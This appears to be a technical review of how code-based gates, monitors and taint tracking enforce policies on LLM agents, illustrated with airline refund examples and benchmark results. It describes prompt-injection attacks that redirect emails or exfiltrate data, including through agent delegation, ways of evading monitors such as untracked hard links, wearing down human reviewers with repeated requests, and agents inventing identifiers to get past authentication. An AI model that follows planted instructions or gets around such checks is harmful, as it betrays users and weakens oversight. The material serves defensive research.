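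A monitor that can insert actions can solve this problem by performing the missing step itself. The airline's cancellation function could calculate the refund from the fare record and pay it automatically. The refund would then depend on that function working rather than on the model requesting it.

Physical machines need some rules of this kind. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (1994), Knight and Wika identified 42 safety rules for an experimental neurosurgery device and 43 for a research reactor at the University of Virginia. The surgical device uses electromagnets to move a small magnetic "seed" through the brain. Some of its rules are simple limits, such as keeping each requested current between −100 and +100 amps. Others require an action, such as dropping the current to zero if the seed moves faster than 2 millimetres per second.

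A kernel that controls the electromagnets can cut the current itself. It can't as easily take over the reactor's rule that the regulating rod must be adjusted at least once per second according to the power output, because it would need to work out the right adjustment. Certified systems often use timers and simpler backup controllers to handle failures to act. Knight and Wika divided the rules into twelve categories and designed their prototype kernel to enforce the six most closely tied to operating the devices. They judged that adding the others would bring less benefit and make the kernel more expensive and harder to check. Wika likewise concluded in *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995) that a kernel can feasibly enforce the rules directly related to device operation.

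### Three tests for any rule

The theory suggests three questions to ask before giving a job to code:

1. **Do recorded facts settle the rule?** A rule is state-decidable if code can settle it from the proposed action and recorded facts, without interpreting meaning. "Refund no more than the ticket cost" is state-decidable, but "be generous to passengers who had a terrible journey" is not. Even the most powerful edit automaton needs a policy that a program can compute.
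2. **Does the checker get those facts from a source that the model cannot write to?** This follows from Rushby's requirement that the kernel control every variable in P.
3. **Can the checker stop the action before it takes effect?** If it can't, code can only detect the violation afterwards.

An argument in a tool call looks just like a fact from a database, so its source is easy to overlook. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that made up user identifiers and used them to get past authentication checks. A gate avoids this problem if it takes the passenger's identity from the login session instead of the tool call.

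The record of earlier events can be unreliable too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that rules about timing and the relations between events can separate harmful calls from harmless ones more precisely, but depend on content an attacker can write. For example, if an agent may pay only accounts that appear on an invoice in its inbox, an attacker can satisfy the rule by sending an invoice.

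The table applies the three questions to ten jobs.

| Job | Do recorded facts settle it? | Source of the facts | Can code act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Yes | Fare record and payment ledger | Yes |
| Permission to change a booking | Yes | Login session and booking record | Yes |
| Recipient of a payment or message | Yes, given a list of approved recipients | A list that the agent cannot edit | Yes |
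| Rate limit | Yes | A counter in the harness | Yes |
| Output format | Yes | The output itself | Yes, before delivery |
| X-ray dose ceiling | Yes | A running total kept by the kernel | Yes, if the kernel controls the X-ray source |
| Whether a cited court case exists | Yes, if the database is complete | A legal database | Yes, before filing |
| Defamation | No | No record covers truth, meaning and harm | Yes, by delaying publication |
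| Phishing text in incoming email | Only in part | A list of known malicious links, and text the sender wrote | Yes, before delivery |
| Recognising a user in crisis | No | The user's own words | No, because the fault is a failure to respond |

Several of the "yes" answers depend on how narrowly the designer states the rule. A check on output format can use the agent's own text as its source because the rule is about that text, but it doesn't verify the content. A booking code can have the right number of letters without matching any real booking. A check on recipients needs a list that the agent can't change. If the agent can update a passenger's contact details and then send a payment to the new address, it can approve its own recipient.

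The X-ray ceiling comes from the neurosurgery device, where the total dose during an operation must stay below 100 millirem. Like the limit on total refunds, it depends on the history of the operation as well as the latest command. A kernel that checked only the size of each exposure would miss an overdose made up of many small ones.

Code can catch invented citations by looking up every court case that a lawyer's agent cites, but the lookup doesn't show whether the agent misstated what a real case decided. To check that, someone has to read the judgment and compare it with the claim. They have more time to do this if code handles the lookups.

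A defamation rule has no comparable first part that code can use to settle many cases. A list of forbidden words would block accurate reports of crimes and miss damaging falsehoods written in polite language. A list of known malicious links is more useful against phishing because attackers reuse links, but it misses messages with a new link or no link.

Sometimes a person can make the judgement and record it for code to check. Suppose the airline waives its cancellation rules for passengers who are seriously ill. Code can't reliably judge whether a doctor's letter justifies a waiver, but it can check whether staff have entered one for this booking. The rule "cancel only if the fare allows it or staff have entered a waiver" is then state-decidable, as long as the agent can't enter waivers.

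A user in crisis is harder to handle with code because a person or a model first has to recognize the crisis, and either can get it wrong. A passenger who writes "I won't need the return flight" may be moving abroad or thinking of suicide, and a search for alarming phrases would miss the message. A gate can't catch the agent's mistake either, because the mistake would be to carry on with an ordinary booking change. Once a person or a model has flagged the conversation, code can display a crisis line's number and transfer the passenger to staff every time.

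## How does a check on actions work, and how much does it help?

Reddy and colleagues write a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function can read the same records as the agent, but it doesn't write to them or call a model. The function is often easy to write. It is harder to give it the right inputs and to make sure that every action passes through it before reaching a tool.

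### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose the airline's agent writes a call to refund a passenger. A gate in the harness could handle the call in six steps:

1. The harness intercepts the call before it reaches the refund tool.
2. The gate parses the arguments and converts them to a standard form, so that "320" and "320.00" both become 32,000 cents. It rejects anything it can't parse, as well as zero and negative amounts.
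3. It reads the current state from the airline's records, including the price paid, earlier refunds and any staff approval.
4. It evaluates the rule.
5. If the rule permits the refund, the harness runs the tool. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason for the rejection in place of a result.
6. The harness records the call, the facts the gate used and the verdict.

The second step matters because the gate and the tool must read the arguments the same way. If the gate treats the comma in "1,000" as a decimal point and reads the number as one, while the tool reads it as one thousand, a refund of 1,000 will pass a limit of 500. The harness can prevent this by sending the tool the converted arguments instead of the model's original text.

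The reason given in the fifth step helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor called FORGE on the τ²-bench airline tasks. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them. The checks added little delay, with a median of less than a millisecond per check when 32 agents ran at once.

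### A refund paid in parts

Suppose the agent may refund a total of up to 500 per booking without staff approval, and the total may never exceed the price paid. A passenger paid 640 for a flight that the airline then cancelled. The agent proposes to refund the full 640, and the gate rejects the call because it has no staff approval. The model might then split the refund into two payments of 320.

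The table compares a gate that checks only the size of each refund with one that also adds up earlier refunds. The second column shows the amount already paid under the running-total gate.

| Proposed refund | Already refunded | Limit of 500 per call | Running total per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0 | Reject | Reject, because 640 needs approval |
| 320 | 0 | Allow | Allow |
| 320 | 320 | Allow | Reject, because the total of 640 needs approval |
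| 320, after staff approve a full refund | 320 | Allow | Allow, because the total equals the price |
| 10 | 640 | Allow | Reject, because the total would exceed the price |

The harness has to store the total with the booking, because the passenger could reset a total stored with the conversation by starting a new chat. A total per booking won't stop someone from collecting small refunds on many bookings, so the airline may also want a daily limit for each passenger or payment card.

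It also matters when the allowance is updated. *Agenra* describes a monitor that deducts from the allowance before the tool runs and doesn't restore the amount if the tool fails. Suppose the payment service stops responding halfway through a refund, and nobody knows whether the money has left. If the harness counted only confirmed payments, the agent could try again and pay twice. Counting the attempt prevents a second payment, but if the first one failed, a staff member has to handle the refund.

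### How a forbidden action can get past a gate

A gate checks only the calls that pass through it. FORGE intercepts the tool calls of several agent frameworks, as well as web requests made through two common Python libraries. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor would miss code that opens a network connection directly.

Shell commands are particularly hard to check because their text may not reveal their effects. *Tether* describes a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and observes what it does. The system keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy permits all of them. It can therefore allow a command that uploads a harmless report but refuse the same command after the agent has copied confidential data into that report.

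The facts can also change between the check and the action, for example if an employee at the airport pays a refund just after the gate finds none. The usual remedy is to check the rule and record the payment in a single database transaction, which puts the final check in the refund tool instead of the harness. FORGE reduces a related risk by delaying its verdict until its records include every event that led to the call. Those records can still be incomplete if one operation starts several tasks at once. *Agenra* avoids the problem in its proofs by assuming that the monitor handles one call at a time.

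When the gate breaks, the harness can fail open and allow the action, or fail closed and block it. The wording of a rule can hide the same choice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes prohibitions, such as "Reject if the fare is non-refundable", from preconditions, such as "Reject unless the fare is refundable". These two rules give the same verdict when the data are complete, but if the fare is missing from the record, the prohibition allows the refund and the precondition blocks it.

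Failing closed can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, which used tools for the workplace chat service Slack, a prohibition never blocked anything because it checked for an argument that the tool it guarded didn't have. When they replaced it with a broader rule that did apply, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

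### The airline experiment

In July 2026 Reddy and colleagues measured how much gates help an airline agent. They used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out changes even when they are forbidden. The agent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and GPT-4.1 simulated the passengers. The agent attempted each task five times without gates and five times with them, for 250 trials in each condition.

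Without gates, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of trials. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates. One blocked cancellations that weren't allowed given the fare, timing, insurance or segments already flown. The others blocked incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hadn't yet read.

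| Test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 trials per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Replication, 15 new trials per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all 5 trials | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 trials per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail control, 8 tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |

The main gain of 12.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky set of trials. The gain also came mostly from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

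The gates helped most when a passenger gave false information. In one task, the passenger misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, the agent handled this task correctly in all 16 trials across several settings. Without them, it succeeded at most once in 16. The cancellation gate read the booking record, so the passenger's claims did not affect whether it allowed the cancellation.

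Blocking the wrong action doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right one. In another task, the gates repeatedly rejected the agent's calls and kept the forbidden changes out of the database, but the agent didn't find a permitted solution and failed all five trials.

### One gate was nearly always wrong

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each block was justified, meaning that the benchmark's reference solution did not include the same call. They checked blocks from the four gates and from a fifth, for basic economy tickets, that they had tested but left out of the main experiment.

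| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 blocks stopped changes that the agent should have made. An airline that installed it without an audit would consistently refuse legitimate requests.

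The cancellation gate accounted for most of the gain. When Reddy and colleagues removed each of the five gates in turn, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. The changes were two to six percentage points, so they are weak evidence about any single gate. The audit also can't show how many forbidden calls a gate missed, because it covered only the calls the gates had blocked.

### Where the gain disappears

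In the benchmark's retail domain, the shop's own tools already reject many forbidden changes and return an error. Gates added nothing there. The small drop in the table could be chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that made a gate refuse corrected calls the tool would have accepted. They conclude that a developer should skip a gate that duplicates the tool's check, or put the rule in the tool.

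The GPT-5.2 result is less certain than the main one. Its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody repeated the run. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 trials, so the model still attempted forbidden changes. On three tasks, however, the gates intervened and the results got worse.

Reddy and colleagues list further limits. They found a benefit in only one domain, and the method works only for state-decidable rules. They wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gates may fit those tasks unusually well. They didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. The explanation given with a rejection may have helped the agent, separately from the block itself. The success rates aren't comparable with public leaderboards, because the gates change the benchmark's environment.

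The gain also depends on the tasks. On eight tasks selected because they often led to violations, the same gates raised success by 30 percentage points instead of 12.4. An operator whose passengers rarely ask for anything forbidden can expect a smaller gain than either.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models follow policies much better. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail. The small retail gain fits Reddy and colleagues' finding that gates add little when the tools themselves enforce the rules.

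The airline results differed between models:

| Model | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Tasks where FORGE blocked a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 12 of 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 2 of 50 |

The gain for GPT-5.2 supports Reddy and colleagues' unrepeated result, because a different team obtained it with different rules. Gemini seldom attempted anything that FORGE would block, so the monitor had little to correct, and Gemini's small decline is probably variation between runs. These models are no longer the newest either. As models attempt fewer forbidden actions, a gate will raise average success less, but it will still block the forbidden actions they do attempt.

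Success rates can also miss violations, because the benchmark mainly compares the final database with the correct one. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and it received full marks in 13 of them.

Yu and colleagues measured violations directly. Their agent was Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, and a separate checker judged every call that changed the airline's records. The share of these calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without gates to 2.6% with them. The policy requires passengers to confirm changes, and if one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the rate without gates is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

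The number of calls that changed records also fell, from 353 to 116. A gate that blocked everything would reduce violations to zero, so the violation rate is informative only alongside task success. In this case, the agent also became more likely to complete an airline task in every one of two, three or four attempts.

### Who writes the rules?

A programmer can write each gate by hand, as Reddy and colleagues did. This works for four rules, but an airline's policy may contain dozens, and someone has to update the code whenever the policy changes.

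A policy language makes the rules shorter and easier to analyse. FORGE uses Datalog, a language developed for querying databases. One of FORGE's airline rules denies a compensation certificate to a customer who has only regular membership and no qualifying delayed or cancelled booking. Given a finite set of facts, Datalog always finishes and produces a single result. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancies before anyone uses them.

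A language model can translate a written policy into such rules. Palumbo and colleagues first circulated their system as the Policy Compiler in February 2026. Yu and colleagues report that success rose from 58% to 98% in an early test on six selected tasks. The much smaller gains on the full benchmark are a better guide to what an operator can expect.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a system that compiles a policy document into program code. Before deployment, the system generates a guard for each tool, which runs before every call to that tool. The paper describes the results on the original τ-Bench airline tasks as encouraging but preliminary. Yu and colleagues explain that a language model writes examples of compliance and violation, and the system regenerates each guard until it passes tests based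 on those examples. If the model misreads the policy, the tests may contain the same mistake as the guard.

A person can catch some of these mistakes. Langflow, a tool for building agents, has a version of these guards and also lets the developer inspect and edit the generated code before approving it.

The guards also have no access to the conversation, as Kang and colleagues point out, so they can't check steps such as a passenger's confirmation. Some required steps aren't part of any guarded call. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses such steps by turning the policy into a graph of the whole workflow and guiding the agent through it. This raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points.

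### How compiled rules go wrong

*NOMOS* gives the most detailed account of errors in compiled rules. A language model reads each clause of the policy and proposes rules, choosing their conditions from a fixed list a person prepared. The system repeats this five times. Ordinary code then discards any rule that cannot work with the available tools, and a majority vote decides which of the remaining rules to keep.

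Before the vote, the code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. In the retail policy, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that look up the customer's identity, so no customer could have logged in. Other rules would have required the passenger's approval just to check the status of a flight.

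Using a larger model didn't eliminate the problem. One of the leading models produced a rule that required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run. The airline domain has no authentication tool, so the gate would have refused every call.

A rule can pass all these structural tests and still be wrong. The compiler turned a telecoms policy's clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old transcripts through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

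Replay works well for finding rules that block too much, because the refusals stand out, but it is less useful for smaller errors. The airline's policy bans changing basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades. *NOMOS* turned the ban into a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for every basic economy booking, including for upgrades, and the rule still passed every automatic check. FORGE's version blocks the call only if it would change the flights themselves.

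### What machine-checked proofs leave open

*Agenra* (August 2026) and *Tether* (November 2026) both use the proof checker Lean to prove that a policy engine behaves as specified, but they address different questions.

*Agenra* examines what happens when someone changes a policy. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to refund booking B and another to refund booking A, and the operator widens the first to cover either booking. If the agent refunds A first, the monitor uses up the widened permission. Although the change nominally gives the agent more authority, it now stops the agent from refunding B, which is legitimate, and lets it refund A a second time, which is forbidden.

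The system can prove that a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A change that preserves every workflow can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every old workflow but also lets the agent send the message twice.

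*Tether* proves limits on what an agent can do under a fixed policy, for example that data marked as secret can never reach an outside host. Its developers at Google DeepMind replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, and the system stopped all 344 attacks within its scope. It also interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. Most of these false alarms occurred when agents made edits to protected files that weren't part of the task, and others when broad text searches opened secret files.

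These figures cover only sessions whose actions the system could fully observe and model. Of the remaining sessions that the developers could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required an understanding of content. An agent that puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or networks. The developers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark sessions, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar work.

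The proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Separate software has to infer those actions from what a command does to the computer, and the proofs don't cover that software. The developers tested it by instructing another AI agent to get around the monitor. Against the first version, 40% of these attacks succeeded, and they didn't depend on any error in the proofs. One cause was that the software failed to track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

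A missing rule is harder to find, because the engine behaves exactly as specified. *Agenra* gives the example of an agent that may send Alice the public parts of a private report. The first policy required the message to contain only public information, but this also allowed the agent to send her unrelated public text. A second rule required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through that tool first. A third rule prevented this by requiring the tool's input to be the report.

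In FORGE's tests, the airline policy allowed the agent only one tool call at a time, but the compiled rules left out this requirement, and FORGE barely reduced violations of it. The agent made several calls in 34.5% of its tool-using turns without FORGE and in 34.0% with it.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy document has a matching rule, and that every rule has a basis in the document. The first check could have caught the omission about multiple calls. Neither can find a requirement that is missing from the document. If the airline's policy never says that refunds must go back to the original payment card, a faithful translation will let the agent send them to any card.

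## How can code limit the harm from instructions hidden in data?

Suppose a passenger gives the airline's agent a letter from her travel agency and asks it to email her itinerary to the address in the letter, but an attacker has replaced that address with their own. The agent writes a call to the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The agent is allowed to send itineraries by email, and the address is well formed, so a gate that checks only this call would allow it. To catch the problem, the gate would also have to check where the address came from.

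The same is true of a message's text. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an email can be safe to send if it depends only on a public document, but unsafe if it depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Taint tracking gives a gate this information. Code marks data from outside sources as untrusted, or tainted, and copies the mark to everything derived from it.

### Labels that follow the data

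FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, can track taint with a few rules. An event is tainted if it brings in untrusted data or depends on a tainted event. A second mark spreads in the same way from confidential files. The monitor blocks any message that carries both marks if it is addressed to an outsider. In a small test, a GPT-4.1 mini agent had to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions to send secret data to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the data in all five trials. With the rule in force, it never sent the data, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

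Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines x and y to produce z, code works out the new labels:

- Integrity: z is T only if x and y are both T.
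- Readers: R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call, using two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. An operator can also apply the first policy to selected arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

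The address in the passenger's letter is labeled U, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the email. The policy would block it even if nobody had altered the letter, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The airline would have to ask the passenger to confirm the address or look it up in its own list of agencies.

Labels spread quickly through a language model because any part of its output may depend on anything in its context. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, a cautious tracker must treat every later call as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Adding labels and policies to an ordinary GPT-4o agent reduced the share of office tasks it completed from 75% to 37%, and the share of Slack tasks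 from 93.3% to 20%.

FIDES reduces this loss by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the text, FIDES can send it to a quarantined model, a language model without tools, and store the answer in another untrusted variable. With the policies on, FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks.

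The planning model can also open a variable, but this makes its whole context untrusted. As a compromise, the design can limit the quarantined model's answer to a fixed set of options. For example, if the model can only answer yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting, an attacker can make the answer wrong but can't use it to pass on new instructions.

AgentDojo also places attacks in the data that tools return. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With policies on, Costa and colleagues found that none of the attacks the policies were meant to stop succeeded. But they had marked every data field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. An airline has no list of the fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass the check.

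### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. They would handle the passenger's letter as follows:

1. The planning model reads the passenger's request but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to read the letter, extract the address, fetch the itinerary and send the email.
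2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model reads the letter and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record its source and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The function returns "allow" or "deny".

If the letter also contains an instruction to refund the ticket, nothing happens, because the program has no refund step. But the letter still determines the address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data that flows through it. The labels and policies in the fourth step have to protect that data.

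How much these checks protect depends on what the policy covers. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent replies to an email under a policy that the subject and body of the reply must be trusted, so a hidden instruction can't change them. But the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from the email's text, and the policy doesn't require that address to be trusted, so an attacker might still redirect the reply.

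A fixed plan also rules out some legitimate tasks. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to figures that Aljumaily and colleagues cite.

The loss can be larger in other settings. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no policies on tool arguments, so the drop comes from planning in advance, and real policies could increase it. Planning in advance is hard partly because the model has to write code to process a tool's output before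 it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents delegate work to each other. In one test with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database where Peters-Gill and colleagues had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent kept the records from its planning model but put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

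Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will cause one agent to put that data into another's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of tool calls.

The remedy splits each request into a message that the next planning model reads and a set of variables that it can't. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the two-part requests. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model. On the delegation benchmark, the two-part requests reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

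### Permissions for a single task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the task needs. Code blocks any call not on the list. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose a new policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes allowing the tools that read messages and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the language model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

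Code treats these two changes differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed replacement. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If a hidden instruction persuades the language model to add a tool for sending email, the solver will detect the new permission and hold the change.

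A narrower policy isn't always safer, though. Suppose the first policy, based on the passenger's request, allows email to any address. After reading the altered letter, the language model might propose allowing only the attacker's address. The solver would accept this change automatically because it reduces the number of permitted calls. Progent's rules check the values of arguments but not where those values came from.

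In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every new permission in these tests to represent a careless user, so the low rates reflect how well the language model wrote policies rather than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

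*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the language model had little basis for leaving them out.

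### Four monitors against the same attacks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks and tasks differ. In November 2026 Aljumaily and colleagues tested several defences on the same 13 tasks, with 12 tools that could send email, delete files or change the settings of industrial equipment. Their four monitors were progressively stricter:

- The first allowed any call to a tool on a list.
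- The second added simple checks on the arguments.
- The third used more careful argument checks.
- The fourth allowed only the actions that the user's request authorised, and stopped confidential data from leaving the system.

They tested the defences with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. They also tested the monitors without a model, on 33 variants of harmful calls. The table shows how many attacks achieved their goal and how many variants each monitor would have allowed.

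| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Harmful variants admitted, no model involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | – |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | – |
| Marked untrusted text and a model that detects attacks | 10% | 0% | – |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 18 of 33 |
| Careful argument checks | 9% | 22% | 6 of 33 |
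| Permissions tied to the request | 1.3% | 7.7% | 1 of 33 |

With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger model did so in 84%. The monitor blocked nearly all of these calls, so the attacks rarely succeeded even though the models often failed to resist them.

The simple argument check and the careful one performed almost identically with the real models, because the models didn't vary the form of the harmful calls. The difference shows in the last column. An operator who tested both only with a fixed set of attacks could easily choose the weaker one.

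For the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack, outperforming the strictest monitor. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt have defeated many defences of this kind. The strictest monitor also had an advantage, because its permissions matched the experiment's definition of an authorised action. Real policies will rarely match the user's intentions so exactly.

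Blocking didn't stop either model from doing its ordinary work. With the strictest monitor, the larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks, the same as without a defence. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71%, because the monitor also blocked unauthorised calls that the model made when it wasn't under attack.

### Human approval in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval only in simulation. Their simulated reviewer caught 90% of harmful calls at first but became less reliable as requests accumulated. The attacker controlled the model completely and could submit many requests.

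Without a monitor, the reviewer eventually approved a severe action in every simulated attack. Even a reviewer who never tired did so in 92.6% of them. Repeated requests can get past a reviewer, as they can a model. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful request, the chance of approving at least one of 25 is about 93%. Limiting the reviewer to one request per episode and automatically refusing any later ones reduced the rate of severe actions to 17.3%.

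Approval was more useful when combined with the strictest monitor, which already blocked all severe actions. Asking the reviewer only about the most dangerous tools added no benefit, but also asking about less dangerous actions whenever the agent had read untrusted data reduced the share of successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%. This required an average of 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

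The exact figures are weak evidence because they depend on an invented reviewer. The simulation also assumes that models become steadily more obedient as attacks get stronger, but this did not hold when the researchers checked it with one of the real models. The finding that a persistent attacker can eventually get past a fallible reviewer is more robust, since it requires only a small chance of error on each attempt.

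### Harmful content in a permitted action

In tests with real models, every attack that got past the strictest monitor came from one task. The agent was allowed to write a report on pressure readings, and the attacker's text caused it to write a false one. Stricter checks on the tool call can't prevent this, because the tool, file and format are all correct.

The other systems have the same gap. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make FIDES's quarantined model return an empty summary. Progent can't stop an attacker from persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product over others the user would also accept. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect changed the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check.

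If a policy also required the content of a report to be trusted, the agent couldn't summarise outside documents. Suppose the airline's agent summarises complaints for staff, and a passenger attaches a letter with hidden text that makes the agent write in the summary that a supervisor has promised compensation. The gate can stop the agent from paying, but an employee who believes the summary could still pay unless the payment system requires a record of the promise.

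Aljumaily and colleagues rated this remaining harm as low, at 3 out of 10, because they scored each tool rather than what the agent wrote with it. A false pressure report could do far more harm in a plant where operators rely on it, so the researchers advise operators to adjust the threshold for human review.

### What a guarantee can mean

If some harmful content will always get through, we need a precise definition of a secure agent. The traditional one, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's private data. Useful agents often fail this test. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone, and so reveals when its user is free.

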